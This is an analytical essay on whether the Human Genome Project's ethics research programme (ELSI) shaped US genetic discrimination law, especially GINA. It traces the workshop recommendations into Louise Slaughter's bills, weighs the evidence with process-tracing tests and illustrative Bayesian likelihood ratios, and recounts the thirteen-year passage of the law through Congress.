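# Can Ethics Research Produce Binding Protections Before AI Causes Harm? The Record of Genetic Discrimination Law

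## The genome project's ethics programme and the laws credited to it

Genetic discrimination is worse treatment of a healthy person because of a genetic test result or a family medical history. In the United States, the federal Genetic Information Nondiscrimination Act of 2008 (GINA) forbids it in health insurance and employment, and many states have their own laws. The US government began funding research into this kind of harm in 1990 through the Human Genome Project, the effort to map and sequence all human DNA. The project reserved part of its budget for studying the ethical, legal and social implications (ELSI) of genetics, and both the programme and the field that grew out of it are known as ELSI. Histories of the programme often credit it with GINA. If they are right, ethics research led to binding law before the harm became common. That is unusual, and people working on other technologies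 want to know how it happened.

The sociologist Alondra Nelson, a former acting director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, proposed in *Science* in September 2025 that AI should have its own ELSI programme. Making Science Public's *Participation at the core* (2025) lists the proposal's four principles as integrated ethics research, sustained funding, community engagement and rigorous evidence-gathering. In *Thick Alignment and the Future of AI Governance* (Nelson and Green, 2026), Nelson presents the genome programme as a source of "ways of thinking" about harms in advance, not as a finished answer.

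Anticipatory ethics research studies a technology's likely harms, and possible responses to them, before those harms are common. A pre-emptive law is a binding law that a legislature passes before the harm it forbids is widespread. (This is different from pre-emption in American law, where federal law displaces state law.) An enforceable protection is a legal duty that a regulator or the injured person can invoke against whoever breaks it, to obtain a penalty or a remedy. Researchers can foresee a harm quite accurately without their work leading to an enforceable protection.

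### What a genetic test could tell an insurer

A predictive genetic test looks for an inherited variant in someone who is well, whereas most medical tests look for a disease the patient may already have. How much the result reveals depends on the gene. The child of a parent with Huntington's disease, a fatal degeneration of the brain that usually begins in middle age, has a 50% chance of carrying the mutation, and the test shows with near certainty whether they do. A harmful variant in BRCA1, a gene that researchers isolated in 1994, raises a woman's risk of breast and ovarian cancer several times over, but some carriers never develop either.

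American insurers in the 1990s had a use for genetic test results. Companies that sold health policies to individuals and small firms estimated each applicant's future medical costs from their health, and could then refuse cover, charge more or exclude a condition. A family history, or a test that pointed to expensive illness in ten years' time, could inform the same estimate. Insurers also had reason to fear that applicants who knew of a bad result would conceal it. Employers had an interest in the results too, because most Americans of working age got their health cover through a job. Many large firms paid their workers' medical bills out of company funds, so for them, hiring a healthy applicant with the Huntington's mutation meant taking on a future expense.

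Genome mapping would also produce tests well before treatments. Juengst (1996), in *Self-Critical Federal Science?*, calls this interval the "therapeutic gap" and reports that most writers thought the special moral burden of genomics lay there, though doctors had coped with similar gaps in HIV testing. The National Human Genome Research Institute (NHGRI), which runs the ELSI programme within the National Institutes of Health (NIH), agreed. Its *Review of the Ethical, Legal and Social Implications Research Program*, which covers 1990 to 1995, describes the gap as the period when the worst consequences might arise. Someone who took a test during the gap could lose insurance because of it and gain very little medically.

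### A share of the genome budget

James Watson, co-discoverer of the structure of DNA and the first head of the genome project at NIH, announced the ethics programme in autumn 1988, in answer to a reporter's question at a press conference. Two official planning studies had already warned about discriminatory uses of test results. But according to Juengst, nobody had suggested that the project itself should pay for work on this problem, and the congressional subcommittee that funds NIH was as surprised as the biologists. The Department of Energy, NIH's partner in the project, joined the programme after Senator Al Gore pressed one of its officials at a hearing in 1989.

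NIH first gave the programme 3 percent of its genome budget and raised the share to about 5 percent within two years, while the Department of Energy gave 3 percent of its own. Congress then made NIH's practice mandatory in the NIH Revitalization Act of 1993, which required "not less than 5 percent" of the genome budget to go to the project's ethical and legal issues (Dolan, Lee and Cho, 2022, *Three decades of ethical, legal, and social implications research*).

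Funding for the programme started at about $1.5 million in fiscal year 1990 and reached $6.3 million in 1995. By the end of fiscal year 1999, NIH had spent more than $58 million on it and the Department of Energy another $18.2 million. The Department later closed its programme, but NIH's kept growing with the genome budget. Benowitz (2014), in *Reflecting On More Than Two Decades Of The Elsi Experiment*, put the running total at nearly $317 million, across more than 480 projects. NHGRI's *Connecting with the Ethical, Legal & Social Implications (ELSI) Research Program* lists $23.53 million for fiscal year 2023. NHGRI's *Renewal of Ethical, Legal and Social Implications (ELSI) Research (Clinical Trial Optional)* (2026) proposes another round of grants for research to "anticipate, identify, examine, and address" the implications of genomics.

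Only part of this money funded work related to discrimination. By the time of its five-year review, NHGRI had funded 126 projects and related activities, and it counted 31 research projects on the use and interpretation of genetic information. That category included DNA forensics and the image of genetics in popular culture as well as insurance. Counting the whole ELSI budget as the cost of GINA would therefore overstate that cost, even assuming the research led to the law.

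Watson's motives remain in dispute. Lori Andrews, a law professor who later chaired the programme's advisory group, reported that Watson said at a meeting on genetics policy that he had wanted "a group that would talk and talk and never get anything done". Dolan and colleagues cite Andrews for the remark, and Andrews had quit the group in protest. But people who had worked with Watson told Hanna (1995), a health policy consultant, that his concern was sincere. One of them recalled that Watson had wanted the molecular biologist Jonathan Beckwith, a sceptic about the genome project, in the group. Watson also urged the group to take on trial studies of genetic screening that it had not planned. One reported remark is weak evidence against these accounts. Even if Watson did want the group to achieve nothing, that would not show what it went on to do.

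### Grants and a Working Group

The programme had two arms, and any claim about its effect on laws should distinguish between them. One arm gave peer-reviewed grants to academics, who proposed their own projects and mostly produced articles and books. The other was the ELSI Working Group, a committee that advised both agencies and could write policy recommendations. It first met in September 1989 under Nancy Wexler, a clinical psychologist, and had only seven members in its early years. In 1991 it set up a task force on genetic information and insurance, which reported in May 1993. A later task force, on the quality and marketing of genetic tests, finished in 1997. The group also lobbied the federal employment regulator about genetic discrimination at work and helped write recommendations on health insurance in 1995.

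According to Dolan and colleagues, the two agencies paid for the Working Group, the committee that addressed recommendations to lawmakers, out of their administrative budgets. This spending was in addition to the fixed percentage earmarked for grants, which funded scholarship. The percentage is the best-known feature of the American model, and Dutch and Norwegian research funders later adopted shares of between 2 and 5 percent.

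Hanna thought neither arm could have much influence on policy. The grant-holders published in journals that few legislators read, and the Working Group had no authority and no clear way to reach the people who had it. A House of Representatives committee had reached much the same view in 1992 and asked for a separate advisory commission.

### Too early and too late

Critics also faulted the programme for acting both too early and too late. Boyer and McEwen, who directed the programme from the 1990s, recall in *Addressing Ethical, Legal, and Social Implications (ELSI)* that the first projects were "largely anticipatory" and that many scientists and policymakers found them too speculative to be useful. Others worried that researchers who had to guess at future harms would exaggerate them. Hanna complained that the programme kept responding after the event. For example, the insurance industry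 produced its own report on genetic testing while the Working Group's task force was still drafting.

Both complaints stem from a problem that the British scholar David Collingridge described in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), now called the Collingridge dilemma. While a technology is young, people can still change its course easily, but they know too little about its effects to say what should change. By the time the effects are plain, industries and habits have formed around the technology, and changing it is slow and expensive. Anticipatory research is meant to provide some of that knowledge sooner, and a legislature that passes a pre-emptive law has decided to act without the rest.

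The programme's work on cystic fibrosis shows how little time ethics research can have to influence practice. After researchers found the gene in the late 1980s, doctors could test healthy people for a single faulty copy, which does the carrier no harm but matters for any children. The Working Group held a workshop on mass screening in September 1990. The genome centre invited proposals for trial studies in April 1991, and the work started in 1992. By early 1993, Hanna writes, the test had become far cheaper, it detected 90 to 95 percent of carriers, and much of the debate about using it had died down. Hanna expected the studies to add little to policy. They came too late to affect whether doctors would test for carriers, but early enough to affect how they did it. Boyer and McEwen report that the results informed a national conference in 1997 and, through it, the guidelines of two professional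 bodies.

Discrimination was in one respect easier to regulate. A legislature could limit what insurers and employers did with test results without restricting the tests themselves, so it did not first have to work out how to guide the development of genetics.

### The dispute of 1996

Andrews succeeded Wexler as chair of the Working Group in 1995. Early in 1996 Francis Collins, who had replaced Watson as director of the genome centre, vetoed a plan for an anthology on behavioural genetics. Andrews resigned that February. She complained that the centre interfered with the group's budget and position statements, and that Collins had "begun to stack" the membership. Collins denied stopping the group from expressing opinions, but said there had to be "some limits to its autonomy". Troy Duster, a sociologist who took over as chair, wanted the group to be independent of the centre and asked why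 social consequences should get 5 percent of the money rather than half.

At the end of April, Collins and a counterpart at the Department of Energy appointed a committee to review the arrangement. Its members concluded in December that the Working Group's mandate was "too broad to be satisfied by any single body". They recommended a smaller committee to coordinate the research and a new advisory committee, under the Secretary of Health and Human Services, to formulate policy. The remaining members of the Working Group resigned, and its work had ended by 1997.

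Boyer and McEwen describe the review as part of routine five-year planning. Dolan and colleagues also give a less charitable reading, that NIH used the review to get rid of a group whose agenda it did not share, but they don't choose between the two. The timing, under three months after Andrews resigned, fits the less charitable reading. But the project's first five-year plan had run its course, and the House committee had wanted policy work moved elsewhere four years earlier. Whatever the motive, from 1997 the programme had no body of its own for making policy, and in 2005 the institute's own advisers wrote that ELSI was "statutorily not capable" of presenting policy recommendations effectively. GINA passed eleven years after the Working Group ended, so crediting the programme with the law requires showing who kept promoting its ideas during those years.

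### The laws and the wording of the credit

The main US laws on genetic discrimination from the period are these:

- **From 1991:** States, beginning with Wisconsin, restrict health insurers' use of genetic tests.
- **1996:** The Health Insurance Portability and Accountability Act (HIPAA) stops group health plans from treating a genetic test result as a pre-existing condition in a person with no diagnosed disease.
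- **2000:** President Bill Clinton, by executive order, forbids federal agencies to discriminate against their employees on genetic grounds.
- **2008:** GINA extends protection to health insurance generally and to private employment.

NHGRI claims cautiously that ELSI scholarship "contributed momentum to the enactment" of GINA. "Momentum" suggests that the bill was already moving, perhaps for reasons unconnected with the research, and might have passed without it, only later. Benowitz, then a communications director at the institute, used the phrase "helped lead to the passage", which makes the research one cause among several without indicating how much it mattered. The sentence is loose enough that its subject could be discrimination itself. Boyer and McEwen make a stronger claim when they write that the early work "provided a foundation" for GINA's passage, which implies that without the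 research the law would have been different or would not have passed.

Dolan and colleagues make a weaker claim about HIPAA than about GINA. They call ELSI research an "upstream contributor" to several outcomes, including HIPAA, which means that it supplied ideas early and other people decided what to do with them. They list GINA among the policy outcomes that ELSI research "produced". That stronger claim is false if patients' groups, scientists and legislators would have got the law passed without the research. The institute's claim of "momentum" would still hold in that case, as long as somebody used the research to win votes or time.

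These authors all have ties to the programme. Boyer and McEwen ran it, Benowitz worked for the institute that houses it, and Dolan and colleagues wrote partly from a research centre that the institute funds. These ties do not make them wrong, but each asserts the link to GINA in passing, without comparing the researchers' recommendations with the law Congress wrote.

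## Tracing the researchers' recommendations into the bills

Nobody can observe whether Congress would have written GINA without the ELSI programme. Political scientists who study a single case like this use process tracing. For each rival explanation of an event, they work out what evidence should exist at each step if the explanation is correct, then check the record for that evidence. The record here is fairly good. The programme's advisers published what they wanted from Congress in 1995 and 1997, the bills are public, and a thesis student surveyed the people involved in 2001.

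### Four tests of a causal claim

The value of evidence for a claim depends on how likely the evidence would be if the claim were true and how likely it would be if the claim were false. Stephen Van Evera's *Guide to Methods for Students of Political Science* (1997) uses these two likelihoods to distinguish four tests.

A hoop test is a test that a true claim must pass. For example, if a workshop's advice shaped a clause in a bill, the advice must have existed before somebody drafted the clause. Failing the test rules out a claim, but passing it shows only that the claim is still possible, as several others usually are.

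A smoking gun test looks for evidence that would nearly settle a claim if found, but whose absence means little. If a congressional aide wrote to a researcher asking for wording, and the wording in the reply appeared in the bill, it would be hard to deny that the researcher influenced the bill. But most aides leave no such letter, so failing to find one would barely count against the claim.

A bill that stops insurers from using genetic tests is only "straw in the wind" evidence that its sponsor followed ELSI advice, meaning it fits that claim slightly better than it fits the alternatives. A sponsor who had only listened to frightened patients would also write such a bill. A complete drafting file, recording where each clause came from, would be a "doubly decisive" test. It would confirm the claim if the workshop was among the sources and refute it if it was not, but historians of legislation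 seldom get such a file.

The claim that ELSI research led to GINA might mean that the research gave a legislator the idea, supplied the wording, or won votes. Ideas and wording are easier to trace than influence on votes, because evidence of them survives in the bills and in the drafters' memories.

### The 1993 insurance report

According to Human Genome News' *Insurance Task Force Makes Recommendations* (1993), the Working Group's task force on genetic information and insurance included doctors, geneticists, lawyers, ethicists, and representatives of insurers, disability associations and an organisation of state governments. It mainly recommended that people be eligible for health insurance regardless of what was known about their past, present or future health. Because this covered all health information, not only genetic information, insurers would have no use for genetic tests.

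The task force addressed some of its advice to President Clinton's task force on health reform. According to a newsletter in the Human Genome Project Information Archive, the First Lady had by early 1994 several times cited the genome project as one more reason for reform. Pamela DeWeese writes in her Virginia Tech thesis, *The ELSI Research Program and Genetic Nondiscrimination Legislation*, that the administration put the recommendations into its health bill, which failed in Congress. But Clinton had campaigned on universal coverage in 1992, before the task force reported, so the report probably gave the administration an extra argument for something it already meant to do.

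The hypothesis that GINA's text came from the 1993 report fails a hoop test. The task force wanted to stop insurers from basing prices on a person's current health, which Congress largely did in the Affordable Care Act of 2010. GINA covers only genetic information, and its own terms leave insurers free to price policies on current health. The report may have mattered indirectly. After general reform failed, the Working Group turned to rules for genetic information alone, which Congress could pass without rebuilding the insurance system.

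### From a workshop to the first bill

In July 1995 the Working Group held a one-day workshop with the National Action Plan on Breast Cancer, a public-private partnership coordinated by the federal health department. Scientists and insurance representatives took part, according to NHGRI's *Workshop on Genetic Discrimination and Health Insurance*. The Working Group and the Action Plan then wrote four recommendations for federal and state policymakers. Insurers should not use genetic information, or a person's request for genetic services, to deny or limit cover. They should not use either to set different rates. They should not ask for genetic information. Insurers and anyone else holding genetic information should not release it without the person's written authorisation, obtained separately for each disclosure.

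Hudson, Rothenberg and colleagues published the recommendations in *Science* the same year, in a paper titled *Genetic Discrimination and Health Insurance*. Kathy Hudson led policy coordination at the genome centre. Her co-authors included Lori Andrews, then chair of the Working Group, and Francis Collins, the centre's director. So if this paper shaped a law, most of the credit belongs to the programme's advisory committee and the centre's policy staff, not to research grants.

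Louise Slaughter, a Democratic representative from New York, introduced the *Genetic Information Nondiscrimination in Health Insurance Act of 1995* in the House on 7 December 1995, less than five months after the workshop. The bill was the earliest predecessor of GINA, and it covers all four recommendations. Much of the overlap proves little, since any bill on the subject would forbid insurers to refuse people over a genetic test. But the disclosure clause is close to conclusive evidence that the bill took wording from the workshop. The workshop recommended a separate authorisation for each release, stating "to whom the disclosure would be made", and Slaughter's bill requires the same procedure and uses the same seven words. Two drafters working independently could both decide to require consent, but they would be unlikely to choose the same unusual procedure and describe it in the same words.

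The definition of genetic information is weaker evidence of borrowing. DeWeese's glossary, citing the Hudson paper, defines it as information about "genes, gene products, or inherited characteristics", and Slaughter's bill uses the same phrase. But so does a U.S. House of Representatives bill that Cliff Stearns, a Florida Republican, had introduced a few weeks earlier. Slaughter's and Stearns's offices may both have taken the phrase from the workshop, or the workshop and both offices may have used an older source.

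Slaughter gave two different accounts of where the bill came from. Slaughter (2013), in *Genetic Information Non-Discrimination Act*, recalled that "a seminal journal article by Francis Collins and others" had piqued her interest, and cited the Hudson paper. This is direct testimony from the sponsor, but she gave it eighteen years later, when Collins was director of NIH and the law was a shared success. Slaughter (1996), in *Genetic Information and Health Insurance Reform*, told the House that she had closely followed the reports on the discovery of BRCA1 as chair of its Women's Health Task Force. She also mentioned past discrimination over sickle-cell anaemia and women who avoided testing for fear of losing their insurance, but she did not mention the workshop, the paper or ELSI.

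The two accounts are compatible. The breast cancer gene could have drawn Slaughter to the subject, and the paper could have shown what a bill should contain. A short speech to colleagues would not normally cite sources, so her not mentioning the paper is only weak evidence that it didn't influence her. Still, the 1996 speech is a reason to doubt that the workshop gave Slaughter the idea. The idea was older in any case, since Wisconsin's law was already four years old when she introduced the bill. Reilly (1997), in *Fear of Genetic Discrimination Drives Legislative Interest*, reports that the number of bills on genetic information had grown steadily since 1989, and that the early ones dealt almost entirely with health insurers.

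Slaughter's bill also went beyond the four insurance recommendations it was modeled on by giving injured people a private right of action, meaning they could sue without waiting for a regulator. The recommendations did not address enforcement.

The institute's fact sheet *Genetic Discrimination in Health Insurance* (2004) also credits the recommendations of the Working Group and its workshops with having "led, in part," to new federal and state legislation, and describes HIPAA first. The workplace workshop cannot have influenced HIPAA, because it took place in October 1996, two months after Clinton signed the act. The insurance recommendations came early enough, but they did not include HIPAA's clause on pre-existing conditions.

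The evening before the House debated health insurance reform in March 1996, Slaughter said that both parties' versions had taken up part of her bill. This is possible, since a ban on varying the "terms, or conditions" of coverage would also prohibit exclusions for pre-existing conditions. Another member gave a competing account, telling a U.S. House of Representatives hearing in 2001 about working to get HIPAA's final genetic language included. This evidence makes a link from the workshop to HIPAA plausible but does not establish it.

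### The workplace

In April 1991, long before its workshops, the Working Group sent a statement to the employment regulator, the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC). The group pointed out that the Americans with Disabilities Act, passed the year before, did not explicitly protect people with a genetic predisposition to disease. About three years of negotiation followed. In 1995 the EEOC issued guidance that an employer breaks the act by treating a healthy worker as disabled because of genetic information, and gave the example of someone with a gene that raises the risk of colon cancer.

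This route has the clearest sequence: a dated request, talks with a named agency, and guidance issued in response. But guidance only states how a regulator interprets a law, and courts can disagree. DeWeese points out that it was unclear whether the guidance covered healthy carriers of recessive mutations. In 1999 the Supreme Court narrowed the definition of disability in three cases, none of them about genetics, which made the guidance look weaker still. The guidance may even have slowed the binding law, because opponents of an employment bill argued that the disability act already provided enough protection.

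The second workshop with the breast cancer group, in October 1996, produced five recommendations on employment. *Science* published them in March 1997 in a paper whose lead author was the law professor Karen Rothenberg. That July, Clinton told the Department of Labor to report on genetic information at work, and NHGRI staff helped write the report. Vice President Gore released it in January 1998 and announced the administration's support for a federal law. Clinton's executive order of February 2000, which covered 2.8 million federal employees, drew on the report, according to DeWeese. NHGRI had people involved at each stage, so its recommendations could easily have reached those drafting the order. It is harder to tell whether they changed the order's contents, because the Departments of Labor and Justice and the EEOC also took part.

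Slaughter's bill gained a section on employment in 1999, according to NHGRI's *Timeline of the Genetic Information Nondiscrimination Act (GINA)*. Slaughter explains that her bill was merged with a separate, more recent one. GINA's employment provisions therefore have a separate origin, and the textual match in the 1995 insurance bill is not evidence of where they came from.

### A model privacy act

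Of the work that came from funded research projects, the draft Genetic Privacy Act is the most likely to have influenced the bills. George Annas and colleagues at Boston University wrote it as a model law for legislators to adopt, with money from the Department of Energy's ELSI programme. It would have required a person's authorisation before anyone collected or analysed their DNA.

Congress did not adopt the draft. The summary of NHGRI's *ERPEG Final Report* (2000), by a group that the two agencies' advisory councils had set up to review the grants, credits the draft with "a direct impact on legislative activity at the State level". The body of the report, as DeWeese quotes it, makes the milder claim that the draft "helped stimulate" such activity, and adds that it is difficult to "show a direct correlation" between conceptual work of this kind and policy. Even a bill that dies in committee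 counts as legislative activity. State legislators introduced more than a hundred bills on genetic discrimination in 2000 alone, and their interest had been growing for years before Annas's group finished.

A researcher could still test the claim by searching for the draft's most unusual clauses in state bills from before and after its publication in 1995. If the clauses appeared only afterwards, and mostly in states whose legislators had been in touch with Annas's group, the case for influence would be strong.

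### DeWeese's study of six bills

DeWeese made the only systematic attempt to measure the workshops' influence. Of the nine bills on genetic discrimination in the Congress of 1999–2000, DeWeese dropped three that were mainly about health care reform and used text-analysis software to condense the other six to their most important sentences. DeWeese turned the nine workshop recommendations into a checklist of five "prohibited acts": denying or limiting cover, adjusting rates, disclosing results without consent, requesting or requiring genetic information, and violating the law's provisions. The last fits the list less naturally, and a bill matched it if it had an enforceable penalty. Each bill's score was the share of the five it matched.

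Three bills scored 100 percent: H.R. 2457 (Slaughter), H.R. 2555 (Stearns) and S. 1322, from the Democratic senator Tom Daschle. Slaughter's narrower insurance bill, H.R. 306, and S. 543, from the Republican senator Olympia Snowe, scored 80 percent because they lacked an enforceable penalty. H.R. 293, from the Republican representative John Sweeney, scored 40 percent because it didn't address denial of coverage, rates or penalties. All six bills restricted disclosure and collection, but only three had an enforceable penalty.

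These scores are weak evidence of influence, mainly because DeWeese took the checklist's categories from a study of state and federal laws that existed before 1996. A bill could score highly just by resembling those laws.

Slaughter's 1995 bill, for example, scores five out of five by the same method, including a match for an enforceable penalty. But the recommendation on penalties came from the workplace workshop, which met ten months after Slaughter introduced the bill. At least that match must have another cause, and the scores don't show this.

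DeWeese's coding was also rough. DeWeese selected H.R. 293 partly because it aimed to stop insurers from adjusting premiums on genetic grounds, but then scored it as having no provision on rates. DeWeese counted H.R. 2457 as covering employers because the word "employer" appeared in a definition, although the bill had a section on employment.

DeWeese also sent a survey to everyone who could be identified as having drafted the recommendations, reviewed the ELSI programme or sponsored the bills. Seven letters were undeliverable, and 19 of the remaining 39 people replied. Eleven of the 19 had taken part in the workshops or the legislation. Of these, seven said that, as far as they knew, the legislation included the recommendations, one said it did not, one did not know and two gave no answer. Slaughter and a member of the committee that reviewed ELSI said Congress had adopted all of the recommendations,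 while three workshop participants said it had adopted part of them.

Most of the eleven had become involved through the workshops, so DeWeese was asking them whether Congress had followed their own advice. The question also treated "the legislation" as a whole, although there were several competing bills. The one person who answered no complained that it was "too vague, much legislation on the table, none passed".

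Four respondents reported an actual exchange of content. Slaughter, Hudson and Sue Levi-Perl, a member of the insurance task force, said they had passed on or received the recommendations in person. Hudson and Rothenberg also mentioned published documents. Slaughter, who wrote bills, and Hudson, who wrote recommendations, both described direct contact. These accounts are better evidence than any of the percentages, though a dated letter or a marked-up draft would strengthen them.

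DeWeese concluded that the programme had made "a substantial impact" on the legislation, but conceded that a correlation between the texts does not show that one influenced the other. Congress passed none of the six bills, and drafters kept changing the wording afterwards. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Genetic Non-Discrimination in Insurance and Employment* (2003), a 2002 Senate bill would have penalised employers only if they "intentionally" requested genetic information, a condition that competing bills lacked. To find out what survived, one has to compare the recommendations with the law itself.

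### The nine recommendations and GINA as enacted

The table sets each recommendation beside the law that President Bush signed on 21 May 2008.

| Workshop recommendation | GINA as enacted | Fit |
|---|---|---|
| Insurers may not use genetic information, or a request for genetic services, to deny or limit cover | Bars eligibility rules based on genetic information, and counts a request for genetic services as genetic information | Close |
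| Insurers may not set different rates | Bars adjusting a group's or an individual's premiums on the basis of genetic information | Close |
| Insurers may not request or require genetic information | Bars requiring tests, and bars collecting information for underwriting or before enrolment; allows limited requests for research and for deciding claims | Narrower |
| Insurers and other holders may not release information without written authorisation for each disclosure | Bars insurers from using or disclosing it for underwriting; leaves other disclosures by insurers to general medical privacy rules | Mostly dropped |
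| Employers may not use genetic information in hiring or firing unless it is job related | Bars its use in hiring, firing, pay and conditions, with no exception for job-related information | Stricter |
| Employers may not request it unless it is job related or the law requires it, and need written consent each time | Bars requesting, requiring or buying it, with six listed exceptions | Same aim, other exceptions |
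| Employers should have restricted access to genetic information in medical records and insurance claims | No separate clause; the general ban on acquiring information applies, except where an employer learns a family history inadvertently | Partial |
| Employers may not release it without written authorisation for each disclosure | Bars disclosure except in six listed cases | Same aim, other method |
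| Strong enforcement, including a private right of action | Workers can sue, but must first file a charge with the EEOC | Close, with a condition |

GINA deals with the subject of every recommendation. This could mean that the recommendations influenced the law, but the same overlap would be expected if they were simply a sensible list of the ways insurers and employers can misuse a test result. The details are more informative, and they include evidence both for and against influence.

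The workshop recommended protecting people who had merely asked for genetic services, in case an insurer took the request itself as a sign of risk. Slaughter's 1995 bill includes this unusual protection, and GINA includes it in the definition of genetic information. Another drafter could have thought of it independently, but its presence in all three documents is consistent with it having come from the workshop.

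The disclosure clause, which ties the 1995 bill so closely to the workshop, was later dropped, probably because of HIPAA. Slaughter writes that after HIPAA passed, she had the bill redrafted to fit that act's structure and fill its gaps. Federal rules under HIPAA later governed disclosures of medical information in general, so a special procedure for genetic information was less necessary. Part of the match on eligibility also comes from HIPAA. According to a U.S. Senate committee report (2007), HIPAA already barred group plans from discriminating against individual members on genetic grounds, and GINA clarified what counted as genetic information.

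The employment provisions take much of their form from civil rights law. The workshop's recommendations would have let employers use genetic information if they could prove it was job related, a defence also found in disability law. GINA has no such defence, so on this point Congress protected workers more than the researchers had asked. Negotiators matched the penalties to those in the Civil Rights Act of 1964 and the disability act, so a worker must go to the EEOC before suing.

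GINA also contains provisions with no counterpart in the nine recommendations. It covers genetic information about fetuses and embryos, and it rules out disparate-impact claims, in which a plaintiff challenges a neutral practice that harms a protected group and does not have to prove intent. There is a strong case that the workshops shaped the first insurance bill, and a weaker case that they shaped the final statute, which other people had rewritten for more than a decade.

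### Putting numbers on the evidence

Bayes' rule gives a way to say how much stronger one piece of evidence is than another. It works with odds:

odds after the evidence = odds before × (chance of the evidence if the claim is true ÷ chance of the evidence if it is false)

The fraction in brackets is the likelihood ratio. A ratio of 1 means the evidence is worthless, because it was equally likely whether the claim was true or false. The four tests are special cases. Passing a hoop test gives a modest ratio, because false claims often pass too, while failing one cuts the odds almost to zero. Smoking-gun evidence has a very high ratio because it would hardly ever appear if the claim were false.

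The claim considered here is that the workshops' recommendations shaped the wording of Slaughter's bills. Nobody has measured the probabilities involved, so the values below are illustrative, and readers can substitute their own.

| Evidence | Chance if claim is true | Chance if claim is false | Likelihood ratio | Belief, starting from 50% | Belief, starting from 20% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bill matches all five generic categories | 95% | 80% | 1.2 | 54% | 23% |
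| Sponsor and adviser both report an exchange in person | 60% | 10% | 6 | 86% | 60% |
| The same reports, read sceptically | 60% | 30% | 2 | 67% | 33% |
| Near-identical unusual clause | 40% | 2% | 20 | 95% | 83% |

The first row shows that DeWeese's percentages are weak evidence that the workshops shaped the bill. A perfect score is very likely if they did, but nearly as likely if they did not, so it raises an undecided reader's estimate only from 50 to 54 percent. Reports of an exchange are stronger evidence, because people who never dealt with each other seldom both say that they did. The sceptical row takes into account that sponsors and advisers like to share credit, and that an office can ignore a document it receives.

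Matching text is weak evidence of influence only when it is generic. The disclosure clause matches the text of the recommendations, and it has the highest ratio in the table because a drafter who had never seen them would be very unlikely to write it. Anyone tracing research into a law should therefore look for odd procedures, unusual terms and even copied mistakes, and spend little time counting shared topics.

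The ratios can be multiplied together only if the pieces of evidence are independent. Slaughter's survey answer and her 2013 essay come from the same person, who had worked with the genome institute for years, so together they are little stronger as evidence than either one alone. Workshop participants who had all read the same paper are not independent sources either.

A reader who is 95 percent confident that the disclosure clause came from the researchers' recommendations has reached a conclusion only about the bill's wording. The clause would look the same if Congress was going to ban genetic discrimination anyway and Slaughter's office used the best draft available. It is therefore almost no evidence on whether GINA would have passed without the researchers, with a likelihood ratio close to 1.

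## Weighing the other causes of the genetic discrimination laws

Judging how much ELSI research mattered means estimating what would have happened without it. The answer may differ for each effect that research can have on a law. It can get legislators to take up a problem (the agenda), give them wording (the text), persuade some of them to vote yes (the votes), and make the law pass sooner (the date). Patients, testing companies, court cases and an election could each explain part of the agenda, the votes and the date. The bill took more than twelve years to pass, which is long enough to see when each of these other causes made a difference.

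### Thirteen years in Congress

Slaughter's bill of December 1995 was one of six on genetic discrimination that Roberts (2010), in *Preempting Discrimination*, lists from that Congress. The six bills amounted to four proposals, two of which were introduced in both chambers. Slaughter's won the most support, with 76 cosponsors in the House, though Olympia Snowe's Senate version had only one.

House committee chairs can kill a bill by declining to take it up. By mid-1998 Slaughter had more than 200 cosponsors and tried a discharge petition, which forces a bill to the floor if 218 of the 435 members sign it. Some Republicans would have had to openly defy their leaders to sign, Slaughter explains, and too few did. She also spent a lot of time in those years persuading colleagues that the bill had nothing to do with cloning. In an essay written while the bill was still stuck, Slaughter recalled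 thinking it "simple, straightforward, non-controversial", but the House took six years to hold its first hearing on it.

The bill's prospects improved in 2000, when Clinton's executive order for federal employees gave the bill's supporters some leverage. They improved again in June 2001, when President Bush promised in a radio address to support a ban covering insurers and employers. After the attacks of 11 September, Congress worked mainly on security for two years.

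The Senate passed the bill unanimously in 2003 and again in 2005, but the House did not vote on it either time. In the 2003–2004 Congress, the House bill had 242 cosponsors, more than half the chamber. John Boehner, the Ohio Republican who chaired the education and workforce committee, held a hearing and then did nothing more. Joe Barton of Texas, who chaired the energy and commerce committee, also blocked it. In the next Congress, Slaughter stepped aside and let Judy Biggert, an Illinois Republican, introduce the bill. It had 244 cosponsors and a formal statement of support from the White House but still got no vote. Hudson (2007) attributed the delay to House leaders' apparent sympathy with "the few employer and business groups" that opposed the bill.

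Democrats won both chambers in November 2006. Slaughter and Biggert reintroduced the bill on 16 January 2007, and the House passed it 99 days later by 420 votes to 3.

The election explains this timing better than anything else. Between 2005 and 2007 the president's position did not change and the bill already had majority support, but different people now controlled the House schedule. The obstacle had been a handful of people in the House leadership, not simply the Republican Party. Slaughter credits the Senate votes of 2003 and 2005 to a promise by Democratic leaders to act once they controlled the chamber, but Republicans held the Senate in both years. Slaughter also discounts those unanimous votes because many senators could vote yes knowing that the House would stop the bill.

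The Senate then took another year. Tom Coburn, an Oklahoma Republican and a doctor, placed a hold on the bill, an objection that lets one senator keep a bill from a quick vote. Coburn feared that a worker could sue an employer with its own health plan twice over the same conduct, once under the bill's insurance title and once under its employment title. *Health Insurance, Employment, and the Human Genome* (Feldman and Darnell, 2013) reports that Coburn and ten other senators wrote to the White House in March 2008 asking for amendments. A Democratic staff member on the House energy and commerce committee proposed the compromise, a "firewall" that bars workers from suing under the employment title over conduct that the insurance title already covers. Coburn lifted the hold. The Senate passed the amended bill 95–0 on 24 April 2008 and the House agreed 414–1, with Ron Paul of Texas voting against.

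The workshops had made no recommendation on double liability, so their advice did not help end that last delay. A longer delay might have hurt the bill. Four months after signing GINA, Bush signed amendments that widened the disability act again. Roberts points out that if GINA had still been under debate then, supporters would have found it harder to argue that existing law left a gap.

### The lobbying on both sides

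The main opponent was the Genetic Information Nondiscrimination in Employment Coalition, led by the U.S. Chamber of Commerce. Its members included the National Association of Manufacturers and several associations of personnel managers. They argued that state laws, the disability act and HIPAA already gave enough protection. They also expected lawsuits over health benefits, and large damages for paperwork errors if employers failed to keep genetic information separate from other medical records. Health insurers opposed the bill less strongly, according to I.M. Matters' *Genomics victory marks end of government service for its main proponent*.

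House leaders refused to schedule the bill in 1998, when it covered only health insurance, so it might not have passed any sooner without the employment provisions that Slaughter added in 1999.

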